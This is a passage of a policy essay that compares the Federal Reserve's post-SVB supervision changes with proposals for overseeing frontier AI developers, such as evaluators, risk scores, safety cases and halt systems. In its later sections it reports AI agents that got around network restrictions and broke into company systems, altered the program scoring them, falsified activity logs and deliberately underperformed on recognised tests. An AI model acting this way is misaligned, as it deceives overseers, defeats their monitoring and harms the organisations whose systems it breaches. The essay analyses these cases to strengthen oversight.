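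In November 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) released principles in which it told examiners to focus on material financial risks and staff not to assume that past practices should continue. Bowman said the approach was "not about narrowing our focus—it is about sharpening it." Banks' trade groups praised the principles and Barr criticised them, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight in move praised by industry* (2025).

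*Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced a shorter version in April 2026 and raised the standard for formal criticism. To issue a finding about a bank's safety, examiners must show that the weakness has caused significant harm to the bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if it continued. For an enforcement action over an unsafe practice, both the probability and the harm must be "abnormal", meaning substantially higher than significant. Senior officials can grant exceptions.

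The instructions would have given SVB's examiners clear grounds to act by the autumn of 2022. Under them, any loss that would leave a bank short of capital if its assets were valued at market prices counts as significant harm. SVB had no capital left on that basis by then, although its reported capital looked healthy.

Several other instructions would probably have made supervision of SVB weaker:

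| New instruction | What happened at SVB |
|---|---|
| Use nonbinding observations for lesser weaknesses | Informal advice about interest rate risk from 2020 did not solve the problem |
| Normally make only an observation if a bank finds a serious weakness itself and promptly starts to fix it | SVB itself discovered in 2022 that its interest rate model was unreliable |
| Give management no more weight than other subjects in the overall rating | The overall rating fell to 3 in August 2022 although management was the only subject rated below 2 |
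| Compare practices across large banks only if a senior official decides the benefits outweigh the costs | A comparison of this kind in early 2023 challenged SVB's assumptions about withdrawals |
| Do not require banks to place collateral at the Fed as a condition of borrowing later | SVB could not move its collateral there in time |

Examiners must also usually accept the word of a bank's internal auditors that it has fixed a problem, and may not wait to see whether the fix lasts. If it does not, they can issue a new finding. They can check a fix themselves once they have determined that the auditors are ineffective. At SVB, they issued an urgent finding about the auditors' oversight of liquidity in November 2021, but took almost seven more months, until May 2022, to conclude that the audit department as a whole was ineffective.

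Barr points to a precedent at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their regulator sometimes accepted internal auditors' word that the companies had fixed problems, and in 2018 its inspector general warned that this could impair the regulator's assessments.

Some of the changes would be useful at any bank. Examiners must now describe a problem clearly enough for an ordinary employee to understand it and know what would fix it. Fewer findings about minor paperwork could also make the serious ones stand out. But *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that the principles favour the banks on balance.

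Examiners will find it hardest to estimate the probability of harm before it happens. In November 2021, interest rates were close to zero and SVB was reporting record profits. Its examiners already thought they lacked the evidence for a downgrade, and under the new standard they would also have needed evidence that significant harm was likely. Guynn and Williams ask only for a plausible estimate made in good faith, which should make this easier. But they also encourage banks to report examiners who do not follow the principles, and an examiner who is unsure may decide it is safer to wait.

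### The new ratings rule

The Fed also changed its ratings for large banking groups in November 2025. Under the old system, a group needed satisfactory ratings for capital, liquidity and governance to count as "well managed", a status that affects whether it can expand into new businesses. A single deficient rating created a presumption that the Fed would take enforcement action. SVB's parent received a deficient rating for governance in August 2022. The next month, the Fed declared that the company was not well managed and restricted its acquisitions.

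Barr, who voted against the new rule, says it removes the presumption of enforcement and lets groups with significant governance weaknesses expand. He argues that poor management usually shows up in confused responsibilities and ignored warnings long before it affects capital or liquidity. SVB is an example, since supervisors downgraded its governance rating seven months before its depositors ran. But the old presumption did not produce an enforcement agreement in time, so restoring it would not be enough to make supervisors act quickly.

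### A 30% cut in Washington

In 2025, the Fed announced plans to cut the staff of its Board's supervision division in Washington by 30% by the end of 2026. The deadline is now less than a month away. Guynn and Williams gave no staffing figures in April, so it is unclear how close the division is to the target.

The plan covers the Board's own staff, while the regional Reserve Banks, such as the one in San Francisco, do most day-to-day examination. The Board's staff look for risks across the banking system and compare banks with one another, and their surveillance team identified SVB's losses in June 2022. They also contributed to the delays, because examiners in San Francisco usually sought their agreement before changing a rating. A smaller division might need fewer people to reach a decision, but it would also have fewer staff to detect problems like SVB's at other banks.

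Barr adds that the FDIC and the OCC are also making deep cuts, while Guynn and Williams are telling Fed examiners to rely on other agencies' work wherever they reasonably can. The Treasury's research office, another source of warnings, is shrinking too.

Research that Barr cites found that banks under closer supervision had steadier income and fewer loan losses, and were just as profitable as others. This suggests that closer supervision helps on average, but SVB shows that it can come too late. Supervisory hours on the bank more than tripled between 2019 and 2022 without preventing its failure. The new examiners had to learn about a bank that had quadrupled in size since 2018. The Fed began recruiting their team in the spring of 2021 and did not finish until August 2022, a month after SVB removed the last of its hedges.

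## What the bank reforms suggest for AI oversight

Several recent proposals for overseeing advanced AI borrow from bank supervision. They mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems, which only about five companies build. A developer trains such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a wide range of tasks. Many of these models now work as agents, which use computers and carry out long tasks with little human direction. Outsiders know less about the models than the developers do, and even the developers understand them only partly.

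### What the proposals take from banking

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly and give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, similar to an employee's. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who work alongside employees inside banks. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) had already suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

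*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* describes supervision as the power to demand information combined with wide discretion over what to do with it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills thinks this approach might be the best way to manage the risks without stifling innovation. Discretion is useful when nobody can list the dangers in advance, but it also allows officials to put off acting, as the Fed's examiners did with SVB.

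*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that Amodei's plan leaves out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying its supervisor after a disagreement. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately block a dividend or freeze a product. An evaluator with only a desk and a right to publish can do none of this. The paper proposes paying evaluators from a fund shared by all developers and letting them halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a set level of capability.

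*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows from the Basel accords instead. Its proposal includes a score that would serve as the equivalent of risk-weighted assets. The score is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many people and systems it could affect. Models with higher scores would face more testing, more audits and tighter restrictions.

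Suppose a developer trained a model with 100 units of computing power, and an outside reviewer rates its autonomy at 0.8 and its reach at 0.5. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 40. If the developer instead rates the same model's autonomy at 0.4, the score falls to 20. Mehta expects developers to game the score this way and proposes standard tables for the ratings, much like the output floor for banks.

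Mehta would also count the hours that experts spend trying to make the model misbehave, giving more credit to independent experts and to those with deeper access. If an hour with full access to the model's weights counted as 1 and an hour with only the public version counted as 0.2, an independent team that spent 1,000 hours on the public version would add 200 hours to the total.

The weak point of AI risk scores is that they are hard to calibrate. Researchers could compare German banks' default estimates with actual defaults, but there is no record of AI disasters that would show whether a score of 40 means twice the danger of a score of 20. Mehta acknowledges that the scores could give false assurance and wants to test them in exercises first.

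### Current measures and their bank counterparts

The table sets six measures, some in use and some only proposed, beside the bank tools they most resemble:

| AI measure | Closest bank tool | What it offers | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Resident examiners | Understanding | Developer's records, evaluators' judgment |
| Risk assessments | Banks' own stress tests | Understanding, if someone checks them | Developer's data and tests |
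| Government testing | The Fed's stress test | Understanding, and a limit if officials can block a release | Government's tests, developer's model |
| Safety cases | Living wills | Understanding, if someone tests them | Developer's evidence and argument |
| Containment and halt systems | Bans on certain activities | A limit | Developer's monitoring |
| Waiting periods | Restrictions on growth | A limit | Developer's account of what its models do |

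In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six worked full time, they would put in roughly 11,000 hours a year, less than half the hours Fed examiners spent on SVB in 2022.

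In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for AI that automates research. A developer that judges whether it has crossed its own threshold has some of the same incentives as a bank that estimates the default risk of its own loans. METR's disagreement with Anthropic shows why an outside estimate is useful, though a single case is not evidence of bias.

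The public can see little of METR's evidence. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Bank examiners' findings are normally confidential too, but examiners, unlike METR, can give orders. METR's influence therefore depends on people trusting conclusions they can't check.

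SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic has since said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but their access still depends on Anthropic's voluntary commitment.

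Funding is another unsettled question. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that will also supply evaluators, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no established system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

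Governments can also test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ machine learning experts, whom Mehta compares to the technical staff of central banks. These testers choose their own questions, as the Fed chooses its own stress-test scenario, but they often get less access to a model than the developer's own testers do.

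In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a US proposal for mandatory government testing before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If testing ran late, the government would neither understand the model before its release nor be able to hold it back. The requirement would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish tests on time, and the cuts at the Office of Financial Research show how quickly an agency can lose its staff.

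Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asks for a stronger law. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that the law would require developers to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to report serious incidents. The government could block a release or internal training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but only through a defined procedure. This would protect developers from arbitrary decisions, but officials would need evidence of the risk before any harm had occurred, and SVB's examiners found such evidence hard to assemble.

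Risk assessments depend most heavily on the developer. Lehman's stress tests gave reassuring results because the firm left out its commercial property, so a reviewer would need to ask what an assessment omits before checking its arithmetic. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that at least one independent evaluator publish a review of each developer's risk reports. Such a review would help if the evaluator can request tests the developer did not choose to run.

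A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI, another large developer, says that structured safety documents should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new AI abilities make them harder to write rigorously than in aviation or nuclear power. Writing these documents, like writing a living will, may force a company to discover things about itself, but reviewers would also need to test them by changing their assumptions, as regulators did with Citigroup's plan.

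OpenAI's halt procedures differ in that nobody has to understand why a model is misbehaving to stop it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers models from training to public release. Models train without an internet connection, and the system automatically stops a job if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

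An incident earlier in the year shows why a fast halt alone is not enough. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Being able to halt the agents in 35 seconds would have made little difference if the order came two months late. The automatic stop should help because it does not depend on an engineer interpreting the traffic, but it works only if the monitors detect the breach.

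Waiting periods limit how quickly one model can help build the next. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve future models. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). By comparison, a bank examination can take up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025). Evaluators who had watched the training would have a head start, but two weeks is still a short time to examine an unfamiliar system.

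### Reading a loan and reading a model

A bank supervisor who doubts a property loan can read the contract, check whether the borrower is paying and send someone to value the building. This takes time, but a trained person knows how to do it. The developer of a frontier model has all of its weights, but nobody can read them the way a supervisor reads a loan file. Researchers can work out what some parts of a model do and must infer the rest from its behaviour.

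Better access to information helps AI overseers less than it helped bank supervisors. The Fed and the SEC could have learned much more about Lehman's cash by sharing what each already knew. But evaluators at Anthropic could learn everything the company knows and still be unsure what the evidence means. METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain which was right.

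The contrast is only partial, because Wall Street's bankers could not agree whether Lehman was solvent, and JPMorgan's managers misjudged their own credit portfolio. But Lehman's solvency depended on the value of its property, and the bankers knew what kind of evidence would settle the question, whereas AI researchers don't yet agree on what evidence would show that a highly capable model is safe.

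### Harm without capital

Credit Suisse survived its Archegos loss because the loss was financial and the bank had enough capital to absorb it. If an AI agent disables a hospital's computers or helps someone make a biological weapon, money held in reserve can compensate some victims but cannot prevent or reverse the harm.

Mehta points to two related gaps. Nobody can audit a model's capabilities the way an accountant audits a balance sheet, where assets must equal debts plus capital. AI also has no equivalent of a central bank, which can lend to banks within hours in a panic as the lender of last resort. No institution has a comparable way to stop the damage once a misbehaving AI system has spread.

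The nearest substitute for extra capital is to restrict what a model can do. An agent that cannot reach the internet, move money or copy itself has fewer ways to cause harm, even if its overseers do not fully understand it. Such restrictions protect against dangers nobody has thought of, as capital does, but unlike capital they make the product less useful in ordinary times, because customers want agents that can use the internet and handle payments. Developers will therefore keep asking to relax the restrictions, and someone will have to decide when that is safe.

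Small incidents can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Amodei notes that the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face injured nobody and did little economic damage, but he thinks a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe. Archegos, too, could have cost its banks far more than it did.

### Models that recognise a test

Banks took years to learn how to game the Fed's stress test, and no bank can change what it held on a past balance sheet date.

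Unlike a bank's balance sheet, an AI model acts during the test and can change what the examiner sees. Mehta cites experiments from 2024 in which frontier models could deliberately underperform on tests they recognised. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, some of the agents went further by altering the program that scored them and falsifying records of their activity.

A good test result is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 chances to do something dangerous, and it never does. If the trials resemble real use, the evaluators can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model recognised 900 of the trials as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 100 show how it behaves in real use, and the evaluators can rule out only rates above roughly 3%. They also may not know which 100 those were.

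Keeping tests secret helps less with AI models than with banks, because a model can detect that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, monitor the model's behaviour in real use, and examine its internals for signs that it has detected a test. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a separate system should record what agents do, so that the agents cannot edit their own logs.

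### Building faster than anyone can check

The Fed needed more than a year to assemble the team that took over SVB's supervision, while the bank kept growing. AI capabilities can change over weeks or quarters, as Mehta observes, whereas credit booms build up over years. AI is already advancing far faster than bank regulators can learn about it and write rules, according to three people cited in The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

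Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose building a model takes three months and checking it takes four, with one review team. After two years, the developer has finished eight models and the team has reviewed five. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". Each new model may also inherit problems from one that nobody has finished checking.

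They treat the two times as a warning sign, not a measure of safety, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. Developers would also have to state in advance which checks must be complete before the next step. A second review team could clear the backlog in the example, but only if there are enough qualified people to staff it.

### Where AI is easier to inspect

AI overseers have some advantages over bank supervisors. Evaluators can copy a model, put it in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time. They can also keep an old version and test it again when they think of a new question. Bank supervisors could not rerun Lehman's failure to see whether a different response would have worked better, and the Fed cannot check its projections for a recession that never happens.

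Developers can search their records in a similar way. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It eventually found four cases in which its models had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It is encouraging that the evidence still existed, but nobody had noticed the cases at the time.

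*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the small number of developers makes frontier AI relatively easy for the law to keep track of without a huge increase in government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, with so few developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

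Overseers would still need to look across companies. Mehta gives the example of a jailbreak (a way to get a model to break its safety rules) that works on models from two developers. Each developer sees only its own problem, just as each bank saw only its own swaps with Archegos. Developers may also share cloud providers, training data and testing tools, so one fault could affect several of them.

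AI could do some of the checking. A model can read far more transcripts than six evaluators can, and Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. But an overseer who uses a developer's model to check the developer's own work is like a bank supervisor who relies on the bank's own estimate. Models from different companies would be a better check, as long as they don't all miss the same problems.

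### Who would have the power to act

Regulators may also use new powers badly. Amodei argued in June 2026 that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs, and that AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have missed the real risks. Mehta worries that a government could abuse safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities or to punish companies that had fallen out of political favour. Mehta would therefore restrict how officials may use the reports and make the powers expire unless lawmakers renew them.

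In the United States, Congress has not yet granted such powers. Democrats will take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate.

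Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with contracts and leave the law for later. American banks once supervised one another by contract. Before the Federal Reserve existed, New York's banks let their clearing house inspect any member subject to rumours, and a bank that failed the inspection could lose its membership. A developer could similarly sign a contract that lets a named outsider halt a training run. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything.
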